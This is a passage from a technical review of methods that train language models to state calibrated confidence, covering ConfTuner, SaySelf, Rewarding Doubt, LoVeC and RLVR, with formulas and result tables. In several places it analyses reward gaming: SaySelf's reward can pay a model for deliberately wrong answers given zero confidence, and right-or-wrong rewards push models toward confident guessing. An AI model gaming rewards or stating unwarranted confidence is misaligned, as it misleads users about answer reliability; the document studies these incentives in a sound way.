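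Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, kept the constructed target but replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They began by sampling several answers to each question, turning them into embeddings and computing a matrix of their similarities. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the normalized matrix, the von Neumann entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

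The entropy is zero if all answers have the same meaning and grows as they spread over more meanings. Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers, then converts the entropy into a target confidence $c^*$. The graded answers are generated at low temperature, so they are close to what a user would receive. This corrects for the difference between sampled answers and the most probable ones.

In the last stage, the model reads the question and its own fixed answer, writes a short reflection and states a number $c$. (Jenane and colleagues ask for the probability of being wrong, which is $1-c$.) GRPO trains it with the reward

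$$r = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |c - c^*|).$$

Absolute error works here because the target is already a probability, and it gives a much steadier signal than a Brier reward. With a target of 0.7, stating 0.7 always earns 0.95 and stating 0.9 always earns 0.80. Against a raw correctness label, absolute error would be the improper linear score described earlier.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and compared the two rewards. Each run took 10 to 14 hours on one GPU.

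| Method | ECE, in-domain | AUROC, in-domain | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.519 | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The entropy target depends only on the question, while the Brier reward depends on whether the particular answer was right, which may be why the Brier reward led to a slightly higher AUROC in-domain. On GSM8K the two models ranked answers equally well and differed only in how high their confidences were. A correction fitted to a few graded GSM8K answers might have removed much of that difference. An ECE that is lower on new questions than in-domain is probably partly luck. The comparison covers one model, and the paper doesn't report how well the calibrated entropy itself performs, so it isn't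 clear how much the model lost in learning to imitate it.

### How far the targets limit the result

The main criticism of constructed targets is that training never compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answers are correct, so that confidence can be no better than the targets. Lin and colleagues themselves called supervised fine-tuning less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. A loss on the probabilities of the confidence tokens can also use correctness labels directly, without constructed targets.

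The criticism holds for systematic errors but not for random ones. A target based on ten samples is noisy, but a model trained on thousands of such targets can average out the noise. In all twelve of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, R-Tuning-U had a higher average precision than a conventionally fine-tuned model that sampled ten answers at test time and used their agreement as its confidence. Part of that lead came from more accurate answers. Tao and colleagues' model also had a lower ECE on NQ-Open than the semantic entropy used to set its targets. Averaging can't correct an error that recurs across the training set, such as high confidence in popular misconceptions.

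The argument for these methods is that they are easy to use and need little compute. Lin and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI's API offered it. The method needs no reward model, and any sampling is done before training, when the researcher builds the targets. The trained model then states its confidence in a single output, whereas measuring agreement or entropy takes several samples for every question a user asks.

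Grading the samples is safer when known answers are available, because it gives a repeated mistake a low target. If known answers are scarce, researchers can still use a small graded set to convert agreement or entropy into a probability, as in Jenane and colleagues' second stage. For example, if only 85% of unanimous answers in the graded set are correct, all unanimous answers get a target of 0.85. This corrects the average, but unanimous wrong answers still get the same target as unanimous correct ones.

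## Scoring the probabilities of the confidence tokens

Supervised fine-tuning on text needs constructed confidence labels, because a model can't learn to write "70%" from labels that only mark answers right or wrong. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) keeps the right-or-wrong labels and changes the loss, applying a Brier penalty to the probabilities of the tokens that can express a confidence. The method requires the model's weights, one answer to each training question and a check of whether that answer is right.

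### The tokenized Brier score

In the first stage, the prompt asks for an answer followed by "Confidence:" and a number. At the position of the number, the method reads the raw scores $f_0, \dots, f_N$ of the permitted confidence tokens and converts them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(f_j)}.$$

Token $i$ stands for a confidence of $c_i = i/N$, so with $N = 100$ the token "70" means 0.70. The second stage computes a loss, called the tokenized Brier score, from these probabilities and the correctness label $y$:

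$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, y) = \sum_{i} q_i\,(c_i - y)^2.$$

Each squared term is the penalty for writing a particular confidence token, and the loss multiplies it by the probability that the model writes that token. These probabilities are smooth functions of the model's weights, so gradient descent can minimize the loss directly.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of questions it can't tell apart, and it can only write 50, 70 or 90 as its confidence.

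| Token | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The expected loss is $0.25\,q_{50} + 0.21\,q_{70} + 0.25\,q_{90}$, which is lowest when the model puts all the probability on 70, even though every training label was 0 or 1.

The slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to token $i$'s score $f_i$ is $q_i(s_i - \ell)$, where $s_i$ is the penalty for that token. Suppose the model gives the tokens 50, 70 and 90 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The loss is then 0.05 after a right answer and 0.69 after a wrong one. A right answer raises the score for 90 and lowers the other two, while a wrong answer does the reverse. Averaged over seven right answers and three wrong ones, the slopes are 0.0008, −0.0064 and 0.0056, so a training step raises only the score for 70.

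The same reasoning proves that the loss is proper. If the true probability of a correct answer is $\eta$, the expected penalty for a token with confidence $c_i$ is $(c_i - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$. The expected loss is a weighted average of these penalties, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. The loss is therefore lowest when all the weight is on the token whose confidence is closest to $\eta$, which is how Li and colleagues define a proper scoring rule for stated confidence.

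The loss also penalizes spreading probability over different confidence values, because it equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance of the confidence across tokens. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time and it splits its probability evenly between 50 and 90, its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it always wrote 70. At the optimum the model writes the same number every time for a given answer, so a user doesn't need to average over token probabilities.

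### An exact average in place of a sampled reward

Reinforcement learning could use the same penalty by giving a reward of $-(c_i - y)^2$ for writing token $i$. The average reward over the tokens the model might write is $-\ell(\mathbf{q}, y)$, so both methods follow the same gradient on average. The tokenized Brier score computes this average over all tokens at once, while a policy gradient estimates it from sampled tokens. This would also work with the log score, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues use as a reward, as long as the tokens for 0 and 1 are left out.

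Reinforcement learning provides direct evidence about a confidence value only when the model samples that value, a limitation that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also points out. In the three-token example, a model that samples one confidence per answer writes "70" only one time in five. The exact loss instead updates the probability of every confidence token after every answer.

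The exact loss still depends on whether each answer was right, which adds noise that averages out only over many answers. Its slope also contains the factor $q_i$, so training barely changes a token's probability when it is close to zero, even if that token is the best one.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, make a similar argument for small models that choose from a fixed list of options. Here the sampled action is an answer option, and its probability $p_a$ serves as the confidence. With $c_a = 1$ for the correct option and 0 for the others, and a reward of $c_a - p_a$, the expected policy gradient is

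$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\bigl[(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a\bigr] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2,$$

or half the negative gradient of the Brier score. They conclude that when the correct option is known, training on the score directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is still the right tool when only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. For example, sending a court document to one department shows whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been.

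Less noise doesn't guarantee better calibration. *SanSi* (2026) compares a sampled reward of this kind with a supervised loss in another small decision model. The sampled reward had the lower ECE with each of three random seeds: 0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079. The accuracies were within a point of each other. If the two methods were equally good, the sampled reward would still have the lower ECE with all three seeds one time in eight.

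The equivalence also ends when the model samples other text before its confidence. Let $z$ be the reasoning and answer, and let $R(z) = -\ell(\mathbf{q}(z), y(z))$ be the expected reward once that text is fixed. The full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla R(z)] + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\bigr].$$

ConfTuner follows only the first part, which adjusts the confidence for a given text. The second part changes which reasoning and answers the model writes, and it has to go through the policy gradient because the check of the answer is not differentiable (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). Without the second part, the loss can't train the model to reason better, but it also doesn't reward the model for writing a deliberately wrong answer and giving it a confidence of zero.

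Confidences that span several tokens are a smaller obstacle. If a model writes "73" as two digits, computing the exact average requires the probabilities of the second digit after each possible first digit, which is manageable. A free-form hedge has too many possible sentences to add up. Li and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 100 for Llama but 0 to 9 for their other two models, probably because Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 100, while Qwen splits numbers into digits. On the shorter scale, "7" stands for 7/9, or 0.78, rather than 70%, so a model that is right 70% of the time should write "6".

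### The original experiments

Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually take several steps to answer. The out-of-domain tests were GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers to HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and compared answers on the other datasets with the known answers.

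The baselines were the original models and three other methods. "Ensemble" averages the stated confidences from three prompts, SaySelf trains on confidence labels built from repeated samples, and LACIE trains on preference pairs. Each cell below gives the HotpotQA result, then the mean result across the four out-of-domain datasets.

| Metric and model | Original | Ensemble | LACIE | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
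|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, Llama | 0.480 / 0.226 | 0.425 / 0.238 | 0.295 / 0.225 | 0.336 / 0.228 | 0.041 / 0.125 |
| ECE, Qwen | 0.631 / 0.315 | 0.591 / 0.297 | 0.552 / 0.287 | 0.540 / 0.292 | 0.421 / 0.254 |
| ECE, Ministral | 0.677 / 0.380 | 0.589 / 0.374 | 0.563 / 0.320 | 0.554 / 0.370 | 0.103 / 0.210 |
| AUROC, Llama | 0.688 / 0.568 | 0.604 / 0.590 | 0.723 / 0.598 | 0.660 / 0.575 | 0.738 / 0.658 |
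| AUROC, Qwen | 0.686 / 0.598 | 0.626 / 0.610 | 0.714 / 0.628 | 0.697 / 0.599 | 0.718 / 0.678 |
| AUROC, Ministral | 0.520 / 0.522 | 0.568 / 0.602 | 0.651 / 0.562 | 0.648 / 0.556 | 0.791 / 0.654 |

ConfTuner has the best average in every row, though not the best result on every dataset. Training with a proper loss did not make Qwen well calibrated. Its ECE was still 0.42 on the dataset it was trained on, where only 28.6% of its answers were right. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, and Qwen's training evidently stopped well short of it. The tokens for low confidence may have started with very little probability, which would explain this, but the paper doesn't test it.

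Llama needed an extra supervised fine-tuning term to keep it close to the original model. Without this term, it sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.041 to 0.072. The rest of the loss only compares the confidence tokens with each other, so it doesn't train the model to keep stating a confidence.

Training with ConfTuner took 4 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 26 for LACIE and 120 for SaySelf. ConfTuner used one response to each of its 2,000 questions, while LACIE used 100,000 responses and SaySelf used 9 million. Calibration also depended on the training questions. A Llama model trained on GSM8K instead of those 2,000 questions had a lower ECE on GSM8K (0.075 compared with 0.128) but a much higher one on HotpotQA (0.231).

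In the appendix, untrained P(True) had almost the same average AUROC as ConfTuner on Llama (0.669 against 0.674) but a much higher ECE (0.343 against 0.108). Most of ConfTuner's advantage over P(True) is therefore in the size of the confidences, which a fitted curve might also correct. In another appendix comparison, training only a new output layer on the frozen model, starting from the model's own token embeddings, gave an ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656. Changing the model's internal layers therefore added a modest further improvement.

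The loss doesn't train the answers, but they can change because they depend on the same weights. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA. Ministral's accuracy fell 5.7 points on StrategyQA and rose 5.4 points on TruthfulQA. A developer can avoid this by turning the LoRA weights on only when the model produces its confidence, as in calibration-tuning.

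### Other formats and uses

Llama's calibration also partly transferred to formats it had not been trained on. When prompted to express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o then converted to percentages, it had an average ECE of 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the original model under the same prompt. Its AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the original model.

For closed models, Li and colleagues trained Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's average ECE was 0.097 and its AUROC 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Prompting GPT-4o three times and averaging gave a slightly better AUROC than Llama's, 0.641, but a worse ECE, 0.150. Llama here is a separate predictor of another model's correctness, like those described earlier.

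In the self-correction test, Qwen revised only answers with a confidence below 0.5. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while the original model's accuracy fell slightly on both. The TruthfulQA gain amounts to about 13 questions. The gains were larger in a model cascade, where GPT-4o took over Llama's 100 to 400 least confident answers. For the same number of answers passed on, accuracy was up to 9.3% higher on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% higher on TruthfulQA with ConfTuner's confidences than with the original model's.

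### An independent test on a reasoning model

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ConfTuner on Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. They trained the model on its own responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The out-of-domain figures are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Brier, out-of-domain |
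|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| SFT on accuracy over samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| SFT on probe scores | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

The isotonic regression row adds a baseline that the original paper's main comparison lacks. Isotonic regression, which rescales the stated confidence, had a lower ECE than ConfTuner on TriviaQA but more than twice ConfTuner's ECE on new datasets. ConfTuner also did better than fine-tuning on constructed accuracy labels, although the two methods started from different versions of the model. ConfTuner had the best out-of-domain AUROC and Brier score in the comparison, ahead of Xi and colleagues' method, which trains the model to state a probe's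 scores. The ConfTuner figures come from a single run.

Xi and colleagues also tried GRPO on this model, with a reward for correctness plus a Brier term. In the longest run, 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. This is consistent with the model rarely sampling a low confidence, but they tuned these runs only lightly and don't treat them as evidence that the approach fails.

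Scoring only the final confidence can leave it inconsistent with the model's reasoning. About 22% of the ConfTuner model's responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning. In 28.0% of those, it differed from the final one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the model settled on about 60% in its reasoning and then stated 20%. Software that reads only the final number can ignore the conflict, but a person who reads the whole response can't tell which number the training calibrated.

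## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the stated confidence

ConfTuner scores every confidence token the model might write, while reinforcement learning scores only the number it writes. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 use a reward that depends entirely or almost entirely on how well the stated confidence matches whether the answer is correct. Such a reward does not favor right answers over wrong ones, so it matters whether training can also change the answer.

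### SaySelf

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning on constructed labels, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning. They built the training texts from 90,000 HotpotQA questions.

1. Sample 100 responses to each question and group them by meaning.
2. Keep a response with the right answer, and drop the question if there is none.
3. Set the confidence to that response's share of the 100 samples, rounded to a whole number out of ten.
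4. Have GPT-4 compare one response from each group and write, in the first person, why the model is uncertain.
5. Fine-tune the model on the answer, this rationale and the confidence.

For example, one question was when the town containing the Howard Centre was founded as a garden city. The sampled responses placed the centre in Letchworth, Welwyn Garden City or Cambridge, and the rationale lists all three towns with how likely each one seems.

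Xu and colleagues observe that supervised fine-tuning tends to make the stated confidences too similar. They therefore continue with PPO. The model samples an answer, a rationale and a confidence $c$, and receives the reward

$$R = 1 - 2(y - c)^2,$$

where $y$ is the correctness label. The reward has no separate term for correctness. A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1, and so does a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Xu and colleagues say that the reward encourages accurate, high-confidence predictions, but nothing in the formula pays more for being right.

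PPO still changes the answers, because the model samples them together with the confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $1 - 2p(1-p)$. This is 0.58 at $p = 0.7$ but 1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so training favors answers whose correctness is easy to predict, including deliberately wrong ones.

The table compares Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning alone and after both stages. HotpotQA is the only dataset used in training.

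| Dataset | Error, SFT only | Error, with PPO | Error, always 0 or always 1 | Accuracy, SFT only | Accuracy, with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.359 | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.337 | 0.465 | 46.7% | 53.5% |
| StrategyQA | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| FEVER | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.461 | 55.2% | 53.9% |
| HaluEval | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.158 | 85.3% | 84.3% |
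| ParaRel | 0.363 | 0.327 | 0.368 | 62.0% | 63.2% |

Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell slightly on the other three, so there is no clear sign that the reward harmed the answers. The calibration results are harder to interpret because the formula Xu and colleagues give for ECE has no bins and averages $|y - c|$ over the answers. This average is one minus the improper linear score, so on the p = 0.7 question a model that always states 1.0 has a lower error than a calibrated one.

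The middle column shows the error that a model as accurate as the PPO model would get by always stating 0 or always stating 1, whichever error is lower. Such a model would nearly match SaySelf on HotpotQA and do much better than SaySelf on HaluEval. PPO lowered the error on all six datasets, but the largest improvement, on TruthfulQA, came with a 7-point rise in accuracy, which would lower a confident model's error even if its stated confidence didn't change. These numbers can't be compared with binned ECEs from other papers.

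Xu and colleagues also tried a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. On the p = 0.7 question, the average reward is $0.4c$, which is highest when the model states a confidence of 1.0. The error on HotpotQA with this reward was 0.613, close to the 0.63 that a model of the same accuracy would get by always stating full confidence. On a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, SaySelf's average confidence was 0.74 for the answerable ones and 0.50 for the others, a gap of 0.24. No baseline had a gap above 0.13.

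A citation to "Xu et al. (2024)" may instead refer to *Rejection Improves Reliability*, by Hongshen Xu and colleagues, which also uses reinforcement learning. Its method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, trains models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge and does not produce a numerical confidence.

### The log-score reward in Rewarding Doubt

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score as the reward in *Rewarding Doubt*. Some papers cite the paper as Stangel et al. (2025), after the first author of an earlier version, and others as Bani-Harouni et al. (2026), after the ICLR version.

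The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which training divides by ten to get $c$. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 10 ($c = 1$) would earn minus infinity, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit $c$ to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. However, the clipped formula in their appendix still allows this penalty, because for wrong answers it takes the smaller of $1-c$ and 0.999, which is zero when $c = 1$. Clipping $c$ itself avoids this.

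They then rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 to any output in the wrong format. Even a wrong answer with full confidence gets −1, so omitting the confidence always scores lower than stating one. The table shows this reward for the question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, assuming the rescaling is linear.

| Stated number | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average log score before rescaling |
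|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | −0.61 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.78 | −0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −2.07 |

Stating a confidence of 9 instead of 7 raises the reward by 0.07 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.32 when it is wrong, so 7 is better on average. The difference between 7 and 9 is small, but stating 10 lowers the reward a lot, which helps with models that start out stating near-maximum confidence for almost everything.

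The clipping value sets the penalty for a wrong answer stated with a confidence of 10. With a limit of 0.001, a 10 gets a higher average reward than a 9 only if the answer is right more than 97.8% of the time. Under a Brier reward, the threshold would be 95%. A model trained to the optimum should therefore state 9 for answers that are right 96% of the time. This slight underconfidence comes from combining the log score with a coarse scale.

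### Keeping the answer fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* separates the answer from the confidence during training.

1. The model answers the question.
2. An automatic check grades the answer. For TriviaQA, an answer counts as right if its word overlap with a reference answer has an F1 score above 0.5.
3. The question and the answer become fixed input.
4. The model writes its confidence, and PPO updates the weights using only the confidence tokens.

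The state is the question, the answer and any confidence tokens written so far, and the only action is to choose the next confidence token. Answer tokens are never actions, so unlike SaySelf, this setup prevents the policy gradient from making a wrong answer more likely, even if that answer would make the confidence easy to get right.

When the answer is fixed, an exact average over the eleven permitted confidence numbers, as in ConfTuner, could replace the sampling. Each training run with sampling took seven days on one GPU.

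### Results on short answers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a 4-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA for two epochs on TriviaQA. Its ECE fell from 0.3459 to 0.0226, and its AUROC rose from 0.5858 to 0.8592. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.6310 to 0.6309. The untrained model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, while the trained model used a wider range of numbers. Rescaling alone could not have raised the AUROC.

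The paper's table also lists LACIE, a preference method that simulates a listener, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72. Bani-Harouni and colleagues copied these figures from the LACIE paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in prompts, grading or sampled answers could account for some of the gap. The table gives no accuracy for LACIE.

They also trained four other models on TriviaQA. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

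| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

The method works less well for the Qwen models, whose ECE stayed at 0.13 or above. A calibrated model would have received a higher reward, so training stopped short of the optimum, and the paper doesn't explain why. But both Qwen models have a higher AUROC than the main Llama-3 model, so they learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and only their confidence values are miscalibrated. Isotonic regression on a few hundred graded answers can usually reduce this kind of error and is worth trying before training for longer.

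On QAMPARI, where the model lists several answers and gives each one a confidence, training lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. Accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.8%, a change within the margin of error. Another table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same setting, so these figures are best read as approximate. A model trained only on single answers from TriviaQA reached an ECE of 0.178 on QAMPARI. The gains were less consistent on two multiple-choice datasets from other domains.

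### Whether accuracy suffers

A reward for calibration alone could lower accuracy by reinforcing wrong answers directly, or by changing the answers as a side effect of updating the weights. Holding the answer fixed during training prevents only the first, because at test time the trained model uses the same LoRA weights to write both the answer and the confidence.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 64.97%, which shows that the side effect is possible. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95% confidence intervals barely overlap (65.8% to 67.5% before training and 64.1% to 65.9% after). But Gemma's accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and the other three models changed by less than half a point. Changes in both directions look more like drift than the effect of a reward that favors wrong answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe accuracy as stable, which is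 fair for the five models together but slightly overstates the stability of Llama-3.1.

*Rewarding Doubt* generates the answer and the confidence separately during training, so it would be well suited to turning on the LoRA weights only for the confidence, as calibration-tuning does. Its experiments cover only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first.

### A confidence for every sentence

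A single confidence score is not very informative for a long answer that mixes true and false statements. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that introduced R-Tuning, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one medical example, the model gave a 2 to the false claim that antibiotics treat stiff person syndrome and a 9 to a sentence about treatments that do help. But in a legal example, it gave an 8 to the false claim that a US Supreme Court ruling had made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for evaluating expert evidence.

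The training target is a factuality rating. A language model compares each sentence with Wikipedia pages or search results and rates it from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely right). Divided by ten, this gives a value $f_i$ for sentence $i$, which replaces the correctness label. For a response of $n$ sentences with confidences $c_i$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

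where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. The average reward is highest when $c_i$ equals the expected rating. A calibrated 7 can therefore mean a 70% chance that the sentence is entirely true, or near-certainty that it is mostly true with a small error. This is a looser meaning of confidence than in the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues first train the model with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the format, then with one epoch of either GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, the model samples whole responses. A frozen copy of the original model rates the sentences, because ratings from GPT-4o would cost too much during training.

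Unlike the formula, the published code for GRPO raises the size of each reward to the power 1.5, so that rewards range from about −32 to 32, and then adds a bonus of up to 1.5 for factuality. The bonus is small, but it means that the reward is not purely for stated confidence. The power makes the rule slightly improper. If a sentence is either entirely true or entirely false, and has a 70% chance of being true, the best confidence to state is about 0.72. On a scale of whole numbers, the best choice is still 7.

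For DPO, the original model writes a response and GPT-4o rates its sentences. The preferred text states these ratings as the confidences, while the rejected text pairs the same sentences with different, random numbers. This can miscalibrate the model when ratings are all or nothing. If 70% of a group of indistinguishable sentences were rated 10 and the rest 0, the calibrated confidence, 7, would appear only in rejected texts, and training would push the model toward 10. Intermediate ratings probably keep the problem small in practice.

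### LoVeC's results

Zhang and colleagues trained on WildHallucinations, which covers 7,919 people, things and topics that came up in real conversations with chatbots. They also tested on biographies and on a long-form version of PopQA. For a fair comparison, each Llama-3-8B model in the table below assigned confidences to the same text from the original model. GPT-4o provided the test ratings. The metrics are the Brier score, a version of ECE for graded labels, and the rank correlation between confidence and rating, all multiplied by 100. LUQ, the main baseline, samples several responses and measures how much they agree.

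| Dataset and metric | Original model | LUQ | LoVeC, SFT only | LoVeC, GRPO | LoVeC, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations, Brier | 10.8 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| WildHallucinations, ECE | 6.0 | 21.5 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| WildHallucinations, rank correlation | 9.1 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Biographies, Brier | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Biographies, ECE | 24.1 | 29.5 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
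| Biographies, rank correlation | 1.2 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| PopQA, Brier | 21.7 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| PopQA, ECE | 23.7 | 23.2 | 25.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| PopQA, rank correlation | 4.9 | 62.5 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 |

Both GRPO and DPO clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. They ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, and most of their advantage over it was in calibration. Fitting a curve to LUQ's agreement scores might have closed much of that gap. The practical gain is speed, since LoVeC was about 20 times faster than LUQ in a test with Gemma-2-9B. Averaging LoVeC's stated confidence with LUQ's score raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so sampling still adds information that the stated number lacks. Calibration also carried over better for some models than for others. With Gemma on PopQA, the ECE was 18.1% after GRPO, worse than LUQ's 15.1%.

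The shape of the reward also affected calibration. On WildHallucinations, ECE was 2.5% with the log reward, 8.7% with a squared-error reward and 10.8% with an absolute-error reward. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so the log reward's advantage must have another cause, perhaps its steeper penalty near 0 and 10. Absolute error harms calibration less here than it would with right-or-wrong labels, because many of the targets lie between 0 and 1.

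GRPO also taught the model some of the order of the numbers. After a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's most probable confidences were 10, 9, 8 and 7, in that order, while those of the model with only supervised fine-tuning were 10, 0, 1 and 4. The cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning does not account for the distance between numbers, whereas GRPO's reward for giving a true sentence a 9 is almost as high as for a 10. Zhang and colleagues show this for only a few sentences.

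*LoVeC* also reports results on TriviaQA, where its DPO model had an ECE of 6.9% and an AUROC of 0.712. It describes these results as close to those of *Rewarding Doubt*, but *Rewarding Doubt* had an AUROC of 0.859. The LoVeC model was trained on far fewer examples (about 5,600), none of them from TriviaQA.

Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that reinforcement learning can revise the sentences as well as the confidences. Bani-Harouni and colleagues designed their method to prevent this. In LoVeC's tests, the average factuality of the model's own text was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after GRPO and 0.74 after DPO, and the responses stayed about as long, so there was no sign of deliberately false sentences. There was also little sign that revising the sentences helps. The DPO training pairs differ only in the confidences, yet DPO had a better rank correlation than GRPO on all three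 datasets in the table and a lower ECE on PopQA.

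## Reinforcement learning for correct answers and calibrated confidence together

A reward that scores only the stated confidence does not improve the answers. Developers who want both correct answers and calibrated confidence can train the answers first and the confidence afterwards, or train both with a single reward. The methods in this section use a single reward, mostly by adding a calibration term to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

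### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages confident guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability $p$ therefore has an expected reward of $p$, whatever confidence the model states. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, even if the model states 100% confidence in it. "I don't know" gets 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

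Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that token probabilities rise as well. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured its confidence from the probabilities of its tokens. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A right-or-wrong reward gives the model no reason to keep its probability spread out. Their claim that the optimum puts all the probability on a single response is too strong, though, because the proof in their appendix shows that any mixture of right responses earns the full reward.

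Rising accuracy can hide this change in the ECE, as it did in Xie and colleagues' GRPO run. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the token-based ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 while accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues also report that the positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this error can't exceed the ECE, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

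### The RLCR reward and its theorem

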